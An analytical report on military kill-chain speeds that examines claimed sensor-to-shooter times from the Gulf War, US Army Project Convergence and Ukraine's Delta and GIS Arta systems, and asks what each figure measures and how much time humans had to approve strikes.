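# Sensor-to-shooter times in Ukraine, Gaza, Iran and US experiments, and how long humans had to decide

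## The steps of a strike and where people decide

Sensor-to-shooter time is the time from when a sensor detects a target to when someone orders a weapon to fire at it, or to when the weapon fires. The sensor can be a drone's camera, a radar, a satellite or a listening post, and the shooter can be a gun crew, a missile battery or an aircraft. Armed forces use the figure to show how quickly they can act on what they learn. In recent years, several have reported cutting this time from hours or minutes to minutes or seconds. They credit drones, faster data links and software, some of it using artificial intelligence, that sorts intelligence and proposes targets. These reports also cause worry, because a strike involves decisions that people should take the time to make carefully.

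The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US armed forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The account below follows the public targeting manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior US officers. A newer manual on fast-moving targets, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

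### One truck, six steps

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck under some trees.

**Find.** An analyst notices the truck, or software flags it. It is now an "emerging target", meaning only that it deserves a closer look. The staff may drop it, keep watching, add it to the no-strike list, match it to a target they already planned to hit, leave it for the planners to handle later, or decide they must deal with it now.

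**Fix.** The operator zooms in, and analysts compare the picture with any other intelligence they have, such as an intercepted radio call. They need to determine from observed features whether the truck is carrying rockets or a civilian load such as hay, get coordinates accurate enough for the weapon, and estimate how long the truck will stay within reach.

In the **track** step, someone keeps the camera on the truck. If it drives into a wood and the operator loses it, the fix starts again, and possibly the search too. Tracking continues through all the later steps.

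People make most of the decisions in the **target** step. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may fire) and the lists of restricted targets. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, make sure no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, and present the options to someone with the authority to approve one. The Joint Chiefs concede that this can be slow.

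**Engage.** The order goes to the battery, whose crew must receive and understand it. Identification continues up to and during the shot, in case a bus pulls up next to the targeted truck.

**Assess.** The camera stays on the spot. Did the round hit, what did it damage, and does anyone need to fire again?

A person has to decide five things: whether the truck is what it seems to be, whether attacking it is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable given what the strike would gain, which weapon to use, and whether to fire. The first question belongs mostly to the fix step, although it stays open until the shot, and the other four belong to the target step. The answers also affect one another, since a smaller bomb may make an unacceptable strike acceptable. Computer models help estimate casualties, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the decision to rest on numbers alone.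 Different people may answer different questions, and the person who approves the strike may never have studied the video.

The steps can overlap, since staff can start work on the weapon while the analyst is still identifying the target. The durations of the steps can therefore add up to more than the total time. A single drone armed with a missile can take a target from find to engage, and the Joint Chiefs describe the coordination and approval process in that case as much abbreviated.

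### Why a short time means different things

Militaries handle unexpected targets, like the truck, differently from those they usually know about in advance, like a bridge. In deliberate targeting, staff prepare and approve targets in advance and keep them on a list, often called a target bank. Dynamic targeting deals with targets found or confirmed too late for the planned cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. Some targets fall between the two. For example, planners may know that the enemy has a certain missile launcher and prepare a strike on it without knowing where it will appear.

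If an army reports ten minutes from sensor to shooter and the target was the bridge, those ten minutes were spent on confirmation. According to the Joint Chiefs, the steps on the day of a planned strike only confirm earlier decisions, although staff can still change or cancel the strike. The main examination of the target may have taken place long before. A senior official at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told Human Rights Watch that staff had estimated the civilian harm for all preplanned targets of the 2003 Iraq war many months before it began. A short time then doesn't indicate a rushed decision, but the danger is that the information on the target is out of date.

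If the target was the truck, nearly every step had to happen within the ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards to both kinds of target, but they accept that staff may know a fleeting one in less detail when they strike. Commanders can save significant time by deciding in advance which kinds of vehicle matter, who may approve a strike and how much risk to accept. Staff must still establish that this particular truck is a rocket truck.

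### Four quantities that people confuse

Claims about speed tend to run four measures together.

- **Sensor-to-shooter time** is the elapsed time from detection to the order to fire, or to the firing. Sources differ on both ends, so a figure means little without its start event and its stop event, the two moments between which somebody timed it.
- **The decision window** runs from the moment a person could first judge the target to the last moment at which a judgement could change the outcome.
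- **Review time per decision** is the working time a person actually spends examining one target before approving or rejecting it.
- **Throughput** is the number of targets that a given staff processes in a given period.

An invented example shows how loosely they are connected. A drone detects a truck at 12:00. A clerk retypes the coordinates, and the case reaches the approving officer at 12:10. She examines it for five minutes while colleagues choose a weapon and clear the airspace. The order goes out at 12:30, after which nobody can recall the shell. She handles twelve such cases in an eight-hour shift. Each of the other rows in the table changes one detail of this example.

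| | Sensor-to-shooter time | Decision window | Review time per decision | Throughput per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 min | 20 min | 5 min | 12 |
| A data link replaces the clerk | 22 min | 20 min | 5 min | 12 |
| The officer sees the case only at 12:25 | 30 min | 5 min | 5 min | 12 |
| The officer glances at the case and trusts it | 30 min | 20 min | 30 sec | 12 |
| The drones find more trucks | 30 min | 20 min | 5 min | 48 |

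The data link makes the chain eight minutes faster without reducing the officer's time to decide. In the third row, the chain takes as long as it did originally, but she has three quarters less time to decide because software now assembles the whole proposal before she sees any of it. In the fourth row, the change does not affect the chain's total time.

This independence has limits. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can handle 96 in an eight-hour shift, so a larger caseload requires shorter reviews or more staff. A window can also be so short that it limits how much the reviewer can check. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by the monitoring group Airwars, illustrates this while explaining the technology. An analyst in the story has three minutes to check why software rated a man as a fighter. He gets through part of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms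 the rating. Because the account is fictional, it isn't evidence of how real strikes are reviewed.

### From the Scud hunt to "single-digit minutes"

Militaries wanted a faster kill chain long before the current software existed. Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella write in CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* that turning aerial photographs into a finished target file could take weeks or months in the Second World War. That was fast enough for striking a factory, but a truck carrying a missile would have moved by then, which became a strategic problem in 1991.

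During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. Soviet crews had needed up to 90 minutes to set up and fire such a missile. The Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour, and coalition planners did not know it, according to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study. British teams on the ground searched for the launchers. When they found a target, their message went to the air control centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, and then to a bomber. At least 50 minutes passed between the team identifying the target and the bombs falling. A launcher driving away at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 78 square miles after ten minutes, and of almost 2,000 square miles after fifty.

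Delay was only part of the problem. Pilots overhead saw a mobile launcher with their own eyes on 42 occasions, but could acquire it well enough to release a weapon on only eight. The launchers looked like other trucks on infrared and radar, and the Iraqis had put out good decoys. A faster radio relay would not have helped with the other 34 sightings, because the strikes failed at the fix step. Commanders claimed to have destroyed 16 mobile launchers during the war, but Time magazine later reported that a Pentagon spokesman had admitted the damage was less than they had thought. The Pentagon's survey of the air war, quoted in the RAND study, found no "indisputable proof" that aircraft had destroyed any.

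The US Air Force focused mostly on reducing the time a strike took. Around 2000 General John Jumper, soon to be its chief of staff, challenged the service to destroy emerging targets in "single-digit minutes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). That article describes the goal as striking the target within ten minutes, but the magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* measures the time only until the shooter locks on, before the aircraft has released a weapon.

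Many of the minutes that could be saved were clerical. Major General Daniel Leaf described two training flights to the magazine. In one, a controller talked British pilots onto a target by voice, landmark by landmark, and they needed about ten minutes to find it. In the other, American pilots received the target's heading, distance and description over a data link and attacked in less than a minute. Approval could take much longer. In the 1999 Kosovo war, when more than a dozen nations voted on targets, it took 14 days on average. Distance also limited the speed of a strike, since an aircraft 20 minutes away cannot strike in nine, however fast the data link. This was one reason to arm the Predator drone, which was already watching the target. In Afghanistan, the service also sent Predator video directly to gunship cockpits. Analysts would previously have filtered the video first, so the change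 let crews open fire at once but removed a stage of human review.

By 2002 Jumper was saying that the Air Force did this "in minutes, not hours or days", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War and Transformation*. It is hard to know how typical that was, because an Air Force study of the Afghan campaign, quoted by Human Rights Watch, found that the service had no way to measure how its process for time-sensitive targets performed. The published figures from Iraq in 2003 are single cases and vary widely. In the opening strike, on a bunker where Saddam Hussein was supposedly asleep, the pilots released their bombs five hours after first hearing of a possible mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Baghdad Strikes* quotes an officer who called that speed "unprecedented". The magazine's *Aerospace World Special* says that aircraft struck emerging targets, in some cases, as little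 as five minutes after detection.

One strike from that war has at least two reported times. On 7 April 2003 a B-1 bomber dropped four bombs on a house in Baghdad where, based on an intercepted satellite phone, Saddam Hussein was believed to be meeting his aides. A general at the Pentagon said the strike took 45 minutes, counting from the word that Saddam might have entered the building to the impact. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 405th Air Expeditionary Wing*, a member of the crew said it took 12 minutes, counting from when the crew received the coordinates. Both figures are honest, but the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Lancer Crew's Quick Response* omits the starting point and credits the crew with having "found and destroyed" the target in twelve minutes, although other people had found it and sent them the coordinates. In the US Air Force's *B-1 crew describes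 taking out 'The Big One'*, the pilot said that what the target was mattered less to the crew than having the right weapon and the right coordinates.

That leaves about 33 minutes in which people on the ground had to interpret the tip, prepare the mission, estimate the civilian harm and get a decision from the chain of command. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the estimate was inadequate for lack of time. The bombs killed around 18 civilians, and Saddam survived. None of the 50 such strikes on Iraqi leaders killed its intended target. It is unclear how much of this was due to speed, since the remark about the estimate comes from a single unnamed official. Human Rights Watch places much of the blame on the intelligence, which located a phone only to within a hundred metres, so another hour would have helped only if someone had used it to question the coordinates.

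In April 2019 the US Army and Air Force tested software that translated an Air Force targeting message into the Army's format, so that soldiers no longer had to watch chat windows and retype what they read. Lewellen, Patrick and Jennings, who worked on the project, report in *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster* (2019) that it "only took minutes". That time covers only the transfer of the message, though readers who remember just the headline may think it covers the whole chain. The paper states openly that a test of the complete chain was still only a possibility.

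To assess any claim of this kind, we need to know how much shorter the time became and between which two moments, which steps the saving came from, and whose time was cut. Saving the minutes a clerk spends retyping coordinates doesn't reduce human judgement, but giving the officer less time to decide whether the truck is really a rocket truck may reduce it a great deal.

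## Checking what a reported time covers: Project Convergence

In September 2020 the US Army demonstrated a chain of satellites, drones, software and guns at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Its officers said the chain had cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Journalists watched the demonstration and the Army has held further trials since, so outsiders can check more of this claim than of most. Eight questions are worth asking about any such number, in this order:

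1. What event started the clock?
2. What event stopped it?
3. Does the time include the weapon's flight?
4. Is it a best case, a typical case or a goal?
5. Where does the "before" figure come from?
6. Who measured?
7. Under what conditions?
8. How many attempts failed?

The first three establish which interval somebody timed. Until that is clear, it makes little sense to ask whether the result was typical.

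### The experiment

Project Convergence is a series of Army trials that link sensors and weapons through a shared network. The first lasted six weeks, involved more than 500 people and ended with two days of demonstrations for senior leaders. Its scenario was a land invasion in 2035.

C4ISRNET, a defence news site, described one engagement. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range, and the images went to a ground station in Washington state. There, a program named Prometheus combined the data and marked likely targets, which operators saw on a digital map. Another program, FIRESTORM, then matched the target with a weapon based on the terrain, the distance, the available weapons and the other threats. It also kept two units from firing at the same target, which operators would otherwise have had to prevent by phone. The operators approved its choice with a few clicks, and a long-range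 cannon fired at the target, 40 kilometres away.

Drones served as both sensors and shooters. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* describes an engagement in which image-recognition software on a scout helicopter located an enemy command vehicle, and a Gray Eagle drone then flew in low and hit it with a missile. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the experiment, told reporters that the software found the targets and a person then decided to shoot at them.

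### Which 20 seconds?

C4ISRNET and Aviation Week both reported the number, as did Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, but they attached it to different intervals.

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | A sensor collects data | A weapon receives the order to engage | 20 seconds |
| Breaking Defense | A satellite or drone detects a target | An artillery unit opens fire | Less than 20 seconds |
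| Aviation Week | Not defined ("decision cycle") | Not defined | 20 seconds |

Neither of the first two intervals contains the other. C4ISRNET's interval starts earlier, because a satellite has to take a picture before anybody can detect a target in it, and ends earlier, because a crew needs time to carry out an order. "Decision cycle" could mean either interval, or only the part in which people and software choose what to do.

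The search for the target can drop out of a reported time if nobody asks about the **start event**. This happened to some extent at the second Project Convergence, in 2021. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis there, discussed it in *Project Convergence*, a briefing published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said the teams had worked on speeding up the chain from the satellite down to the gun, but had rather forgotten how hard it is to get a satellite to the right place and how long they might wait for it to come round again. A commander waiting for the satellite's picture would count that wait as part of the delay.

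When a chain has several sensors, its time can be measured from different detections. Fox News reported that operators in Washington state found a rocket launcher by satellite and sent its details to a helicopter at Yuma. The helicopter crew used a small drone to scout ahead and find the launcher again, and then the cannon fired. The time could be counted from the satellite's detection or the drone's. Fox News reported the 20 seconds as the time for the entire process, but unless the drone was already close by, its flight alone would probably have taken longer.

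Without knowing the **stop event**, readers can't tell whether a reported time includes the crew's work. If the clock stops when the order is given, the five minutes a crew might need to load and aim aren't counted.

The 20 seconds can't include **weapon flight**, at least for the long cannon shots. A shell travelling at 1,000 metres a second, about three times the speed of sound, would need 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometres in a straight line, and a real shell takes longer because it flies in an arc and loses speed. This fits C4ISRNET's report that the operators identified the target and sent the orders in less time than the shell needed to arrive. The shell therefore lands well after the 20 seconds are up. In 40 seconds, a truck driving at 30 miles an hour would move more than half a kilometre, and a shell aimed at fixed coordinates would land where the truck had been.

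### Best case, typical case or goal

Sources presented the 20-second figure in different ways. Before the September demonstration, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, which ran the experiment, said that "we have some success doing that in less than 20 seconds", according to Breaking Defense. Roque's *Lessons learned*, an eyewitness report for the defence publisher Janes, describes 20 seconds as one of the experiment's goals, which the Army "seemingly achieved". Aviation Week reported it as a result, without qualification. Fox News was more careful, citing senior developers who said the time had fallen from as much as 20 minutes to as little as 20 seconds "in some cases".

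That last wording compares the slowest old case with the fastest new one. The Army gave only those two extremes, so the ranges in this example are invented. Suppose the old process took 5 to 20 minutes and the new one takes 20 seconds to 5 minutes. Then "from 20 minutes to 20 seconds" is true, but a slow case today takes as long as a quick case did before. Anyone who mistakes the best case for a typical one will plan for a speed that the unit reaches only occasionally.

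### Where the 20 minutes came from

A "before" figure needs the same checks as an "after" figure, but people check it less often. C4ISRNET, Aviation Week and Fox News give no source for the 20 minutes. Murray said more loosely that it took "tens of minutes" to go from identifying a target to putting a round on it. That time included the shell's flight, while his new figure ended when the gun fired, so part of the improvement comes from measuring to an earlier event.

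Lieutenant General James Richardson, who was running Army Futures Command by the time of the CSIS briefing, gave a different baseline. He said that at the National Training Center, the Army's large exercise area in California, it takes an average of about 14 minutes from when a soldier sees the opposing force to when rounds land on it. This figure is better because it is an average with clear end points. With this baseline, cutting the time to 20 seconds is a 42-fold improvement, rather than the 60-fold improvement measured from 20 minutes.

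However, even the 14 minutes come from a different situation, in which a soldier watched vehicles come down a valley during a large exercise, whereas the software searched satellite images of a test range. A fair comparison would give two crews the same targets at the same distance, one crew with the old equipment and one with the new, but none of these accounts describes such a trial. Richardson said that the 2021 event had brought the 14 minutes "down to seconds", which could mean 5 seconds or 90.

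### Who measured, where, and how many attempts failed

The 2020 figure comes from the Army. Reporters saw that events moved quickly, but Roque found them hard to follow at times, and none of the reporters claims to have timed them. The Army's own article, *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (Koester, 2020), quotes a general describing kill chains of "seconds" but doesn't give the number of runs, the timing method or the number of failures. Readers who don't check for these details can mistake a developer's description of a prototype for a test result.

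The Army measured the 2021 event much more thoroughly. *Rigorous data collection and analysis underpins Army modernization progress* (Thompson, 2021) describes a team of nearly 300 people who trained as observers and recorded the runs on the ground and from aircraft. Lambert said the measurements also drew on the systems' own log files, which would be the place to find exact start and stop times. The team came from inside the Army, and Lambert's organisation reported directly to Richardson. Lambert saw this as a protection because it kept the analysts independent of the people promoting particular systems, but it didn't make them independent of the command whose experiment they were judging. The detailed findings went to commanders at the secret and top secret levels, while the public was told only that the times were "seconds".

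Temperatures at Yuma were often above 115 degrees Fahrenheit, which was hard on people and equipment, but conditions were easy in other ways. Programmers on site rewrote the software every night to fix problems, and the closed range presumably had no civilian traffic to confuse with a target. According to C4ISRNET, the time also depended on the quality of the network and on how many relays the data passed through. Murray warned that an enemy would jam and hack these links, leaving much less capacity.

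In 2021, the Army usually ran each scenario for about a week and then disrupted its own network on the Friday. Richardson said only that this "did have an effect". On some days, units' automatic reports of their own positions, sent in some cases hundreds of times a second, also took up 96 percent of the network's capacity. A time measured on a working network is a poor guide to the time on a network under attack, and the public doesn't know how much slower the chain became.

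The number of **failed attempts** is missing too, although some certainly failed in 2020. Roque reports "multiple misfires" and says that people began to ask whether the network was to blame. Aviation Week describes a case in which a Gray Eagle sent target data to a second Gray Eagle, the link between them broke, and the munition didn't hit the target. In another case, the video showed a weapon firing and the target still standing. Coffman called the target-recognition software "brittle". Richardson later said that the biggest lesson of 2020 was the importance of the network, and that many systems could not exchange data because they used different formats. The Army built a laboratory to test the connections before the next event.

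Failures affect the average time as well as the hit rate. Suppose that six of ten attempts take 20 seconds, but in the other four the link breaks and the crew goes back to the old procedure, which takes 20 minutes. The average would be a little over eight minutes, but the Army could still truthfully report a time of 20 seconds.

I would not conclude from all this that the claim was false.

 The evidence supports something narrower: with a working network, data sometimes went from a sensor to an order to fire in about 20 seconds.

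### How long the operator can have had

A reported time also sets an upper limit on how long a person could have spent on a decision, but only if the whole decision fell within the measured period. A decision made before timing started could have taken any amount of time.

C4ISRNET's interval runs from collecting the data to ordering the weapon to engage, so it includes the operator's approval. When the interval was 20 seconds, the operator had less than that, because the images also had to travel to Washington state and the programs had to process them. If those steps hypothetically took 12 seconds, the operator had at most 8. Even if several people worked at the same time, each would have had no more than those 8 seconds.

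The limit applies only to timed runs. If the best run took 20 seconds, an operator in a slower run may still have had several minutes. The limit is also a maximum, not an estimate of how long the operator took, since an operator who has 8 seconds may click after 2.

For the same reason, the claim doesn't show that the time for human judgement fell by a factor of sixty. Under the old process, the operator had at most 20 minutes, but much of that may have been spent on phone calls and on passing coordinates through higher headquarters, a step that Fox News says the new network removed. The time spent looking at the target may have stayed at 15 seconds, or it may have fallen from ten minutes to a few seconds, and either would fit the two totals.

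What a reported time shows also depends on which decisions it includes. The accounts from Yuma describe a person approving the target and the weapon, but they don't describe anyone estimating civilian harm or checking whether the attack was lawful. There was little reason to do either on a test range, but in a war staff would have to do both at some point. A commander might spend a week deciding that crews may attack any rocket launcher in a certain valley, and the bound doesn't cover that week. Staff must still identify each vehicle, and the bound does cover that work if it begins with an image that arrives after timing starts.

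The approving officer may also see less in that time. At the CSIS briefing, Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the 2021 exercise, said that Pentagon policy still required a human decision to use lethal weapons. He said commanders had relied on full-motion video for this decision in the last war, but he expected them to rely in the next one on small amounts of data, enough to give them "that level of trust". This would save network capacity but leave the officer with less evidence for questioning the software's findings.

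### Later events

The Army has continued the series, and what the reported times cover has continued to change. In 2024, Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's chief of staff, reported a speed increase of "two orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold, since the first Project Convergence. The headline of Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) presents this as targeting time, but Miller was talking about how fast data reaches weapons crews. His figure can't refer to the 20-second interval from 2020, because a hundredth of that is a fifth of a second, which is too short for anyone to approve a strike.

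Miller credited part of the gain to simpler procedures. Soldiers had stopped classifying information at a higher level than necessary, so they could send it to allies and other services without routing it through a person. The human step this removed apparently concerned who could see the data, not whether to attack the target.

The fifth event in the main series took place in California in March and April 2025. In its scenario, all the services joined to retake a captured base (Defense One, 2025). By then, the Army was developing a new command network, Next Generation Command and Control. In December 2025 an officer of the 4th Infantry Division, which was testing the network, told The Washington Times (2025) that "we've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds". The old figure was again up to 20 minutes, but this time it covered making sure that the airspace, the troops on the ground and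 the weapon were ready for a strike.

The 2020 and 2025 claims probably describe different improvements, though read together they might suggest that the Army had made the same one twice. The earlier claim likely described prototypes in a demonstration, while ordinary units kept their old procedures, and the later one likely described a smaller part of the chain. Even the later trials started small. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that the division went from firing with one networked artillery system to six only in early 2026.

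The most recent event, Capstone 6, took place at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 and was far larger than the first. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that about 10,000 soldiers took part. Officials declared it a success on the day it ended but acknowledged shortcomings in parts of the new network. In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026), an officer explains that one purpose was to find out how quickly data moves, but the article gives no times.

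The conditions were in some respects more demanding than at Yuma. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that computers generated messages from additional simulated units to load the network with realistic traffic, and that more than 100 assessors recorded the results. It gives no times either. The simulation team was still working on a fuller model of a network under enemy disruption and hoped to have more of it ready for the next experiment. A time from Capstone 6 would be more informative than the one from 2020, but a reader would still need to ask about jamming.

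### The 2025 audit

Project Convergence is the Army's contribution to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to connect all the services and their allies. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for the effort in the 2025 budget year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effort between December 2022 and April 2025. Its auditors read the planning documents, including classified ones, and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

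GAO's *Defense Command and Control* concludes that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its investments or track progress towards its goals. Officials at several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regarded this as unrealistic. A document from October 2024 listed 12 functions that the systems should perform. The auditors welcomed it as a clearer target, but there was still no agreed way to measure progress towards it. They also found that the organisations running experiments often collected lessons without sharing them widely.

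The audit didn't test the 20-second claim or any other time from Project Convergence, so it can't show that the figure is wrong. It does help explain why such figures are hard to compare. Without common measures, each organisation can choose its own start and stop events and its own definition of success. One success in the audit is US Central Command's report that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting methods from a separate series of experiments. That figure measures throughput, not how long any single target took or how long a person looked at it.

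GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework for tracking progress, share the lessons from experiments and deal with the main obstacles, such as excessive secrecy. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first, arguing that an existing process for managing its investments could serve as the framework. GAO replied that it largely could, once it was mature and included clear guidance and a means of tracking progress. GAO lists all three recommendations as open on its web page for the audit.

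## Ukraine: reported times on both sides of the front

In Ukraine, both armies have tried to shorten their kill chains while the enemy jams their radio links and hunts their guns. The times reported from there are therefore more realistic than those from the Yuma test range, where nobody was shooting back, but they are harder to check. Almost all come from interviews and official statements, and several rely on a single person's account.

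### Why Delta has two "before" figures

Delta, the Ukrainian armed forces' battlefield management system, is a digital map that shows friendly and enemy positions to authorised users. It grew out of Aerorosvidka, a volunteer group that began experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates Delta's start to 2016. For years the army largely stuck to paper maps and radios, and Delta spread only after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* reports that in August 2025 the defence minister announced an order to use Delta at every level.

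Two Ukrainian officers have described how much time Ukraine's digital battle management tool saves. Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said that detecting a Russian target and passing on the data for a strike used to take up to 72 hours and now takes about two minutes (Epstein, 2025, *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*). A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps described a much smaller saving to The New York Times, saying that artillery used to open fire no sooner than 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position and now does so after three to five minutes (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026, *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*).

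If both accounts are right, the same software made one chain about 2,000 times faster and the other four to seven times faster. The different end points can't explain this gap, because Myronenko's interval ends when the data goes out, before any gun fires, which alone should make his times shorter. Yet his old time is more than 200 times as long as the battalion's.

The figures differ partly because "up to 72 hours" is a maximum and "at least 20 minutes" is a minimum, so both could describe the same army in the same month. Epstein's article also calls the 72 hours an average, which is hard to reconcile with "as much as".

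The two officers were probably also thinking of different targets. A battalion shelling a nearby trench can get the report from its own observers and then only has to pass it to a gun crew. A report from a satellite or another unit's radio intercept may have to go through several headquarters first, and it can be delayed at each. Neither officer says this outright, but it would fit Myronenko's complaint that the target had often moved by the time the data arrived.

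The new times agree much better than the old ones. Myronenko added that a howitzer crew that is set up and prepared can fire within a few minutes of receiving a command. Adding two or three minutes for the gun to the two minutes for the data gives four or five minutes, close to what the battalion reports. The headline's two minutes to "spot, target, strike" therefore don't include the time the gun needs to fire.

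On the day the chief of staff's figure appeared, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied it to drone strikes, although the officer was talking about artillery, and changed "at least 20 minutes" to "about 20 minutes". The original reporters are also inconsistent about speed. They write that anything moving near the front can be hit "within seconds", but in the attack they describe, the drones took off within minutes of the sighting, and the first one missed.

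*Data-driven warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that Delta verified 130,000 Russian targets in two months, or a little over 2,000 a day across the whole army.

### Tracing the GIS Arta claim

GIS Arta is a separate Ukrainian program that matches artillery targets with the nearest suitable weapon. It takes locations from drones, observers' phones, rangefinders and radars. It also considers ammunition, so it may assign a mortar team to fire on soldiers in the open and a gun battery to fire on a vehicle, according to *Uber for Artillery*, a thread on the Canadian military forum Army.ca. Many articles say it cut the time to fire from 20 minutes to about one.

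The reported times for GIS Arta trace back to May 2022. On 14 May The Times of London reported that an attack usually begins 20 minutes after the enemy's location comes in, and that GIS Arta had reduced this to one or two minutes. The Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program... "Thanks for Musk's Support"* repeated the claim. The same month, Trent Telenko, an American commentator on the war, wrote on Twitter that the program had cut the time from a request for fire to the trigger pull from 20 minutes to 30 seconds. Low (2022) reproduced his thread on a blog. It is unclear whether The Times or Telenko published first, or whether they shared a source. Neither figure comes with a known timing method or count of fire missions.

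The meaning of the 20-minute figure changed as the claim spread. An article quoted in Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable* gives it as the typical time to program coordinates into a gun and fire it. The article treats verifying the target as a further complication, so the 20 minutes apparently exclude the check that matters most for human judgement. In July 2022 a NATO official used the figure for German and Dutch forces, not for Ukraine's own earlier time. He said those forces needed 20 minutes to prepare a German-made howitzer for firing, while Ukrainian soldiers could do it in 50 seconds, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* (2022).

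*UKRAINE CONFLICT*, a June 2022 trade-magazine article, gives the most careful version. It relays a report that the program cut "some response times" from 20 minutes to under a minute, and warns that the effect will vary. Writers more likely copied this figure than measured it, because so many of them give the same round number for different intervals.

Two other figures are reasons for caution. Telenko put the US Army's current time from call to trigger pull at one hour, but Lieutenant General Richardson's average for the National Training Center was about 14 minutes, including the shells' flight. Cooper writes in *….and now something entirely different…* that Kropyva, a different Ukrainian artillery app, cut the time to engage an unplanned target by a factor of three, to one minute. That implies the old time was three minutes, not 20. Either the two apps replaced different procedures, or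 people timed different parts of the work.

The GIS Arta claim of one minute is believable as a best case, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as an average. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, gives about three minutes as the fastest complete targeting cycle that physics allows, since a shell fired at a target 25 kilometres away flies for 75 seconds. That leaves one minute and 45 seconds before the shot. A crew with a loaded gun already aimed close to the target could plausibly fire within a minute of a request.

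### Satellite images and attack drones

Commercial satellite images used to go through a central review in Kyiv, which could delay them by hours or days. Since about the end of 2025, some small Ukrainian units have received images from Vantor, an American satellite company, directly on their phones, tablets and laptops. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article of June 2026, reports that an image can reach a soldier's device in as little as 15 minutes and that the time needed to locate and hit a target has fallen by up to 90 percent.

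These figures cover different intervals. The 15 minutes end when the soldier receives the picture, before anyone has found a target in it, while the 90 percent reduction also covers the search and the strike. Going from 24 hours to 15 minutes would be a 99 percent reduction, while a 90 percent reduction from 24 hours would leave 2.4 hours. The percentage comes from people who took part in the missions and from technology providers, who have an interest in reporting a large reduction.

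The 15 minutes probably also exclude the wait for a satellite to pass overhead, a delay that the analysts of Project Convergence said they had neglected. The wait matters less for these targets, which stay in place, than it would for a moving truck, which a satellite can't follow. In one mission, a Ukrainian brigade noticed fresh tyre tracks at a former farm, concluded that the Russians were storing ammunition there, and sent attack drones.

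Small attack drones have much shorter times. The common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through goggles showing its camera view. Myronenko told Business Insider that one can reach its target in as little as three minutes from launch, depending on the pilot's readiness, the wind and the terrain. This flight time doesn't include the earlier detection and decision to attack. For weapons that reach hundreds of miles, he said, planning and launch preparations alone can take 30 minutes to several hours.

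Crews can cut most of the flight time from the total by launching drones before they have a target. UAS Vision's *80 Seconds from Detection to Destruction* describes an attack in November 2024 or shortly before on a Russian armoured vehicle that had come forward to fire. The FPV drones were already in the air, waiting for a target. Even so, their commander told the troops on the ground that he needed "a few minutes", and the vehicle might have escaped if it hadn't got stuck in the mud. The 80 seconds is how quickly a strike can happen when a drone is waiting nearby, not how quickly a unit can respond if it still has to launch one.

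### Russia: from hours to minutes, in some units

In eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, Russian forces routinely hit targets within minutes of finding them, according to the RUSI study *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026). These forces fought in compact groups that had their own guns and drones, and they could watch a small area closely. The method failed in 2022, when they tried it along a much longer front.

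The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington cites Russian sources who reported frequent delays of up to four hours for artillery missions in the first year of the invasion. Cruise and ballistic missiles took much longer. Ukrainian soldiers cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans remembered a lag of close to three hours between detection and fire. Having accounts from both sides of the front makes delays of this length more credible.

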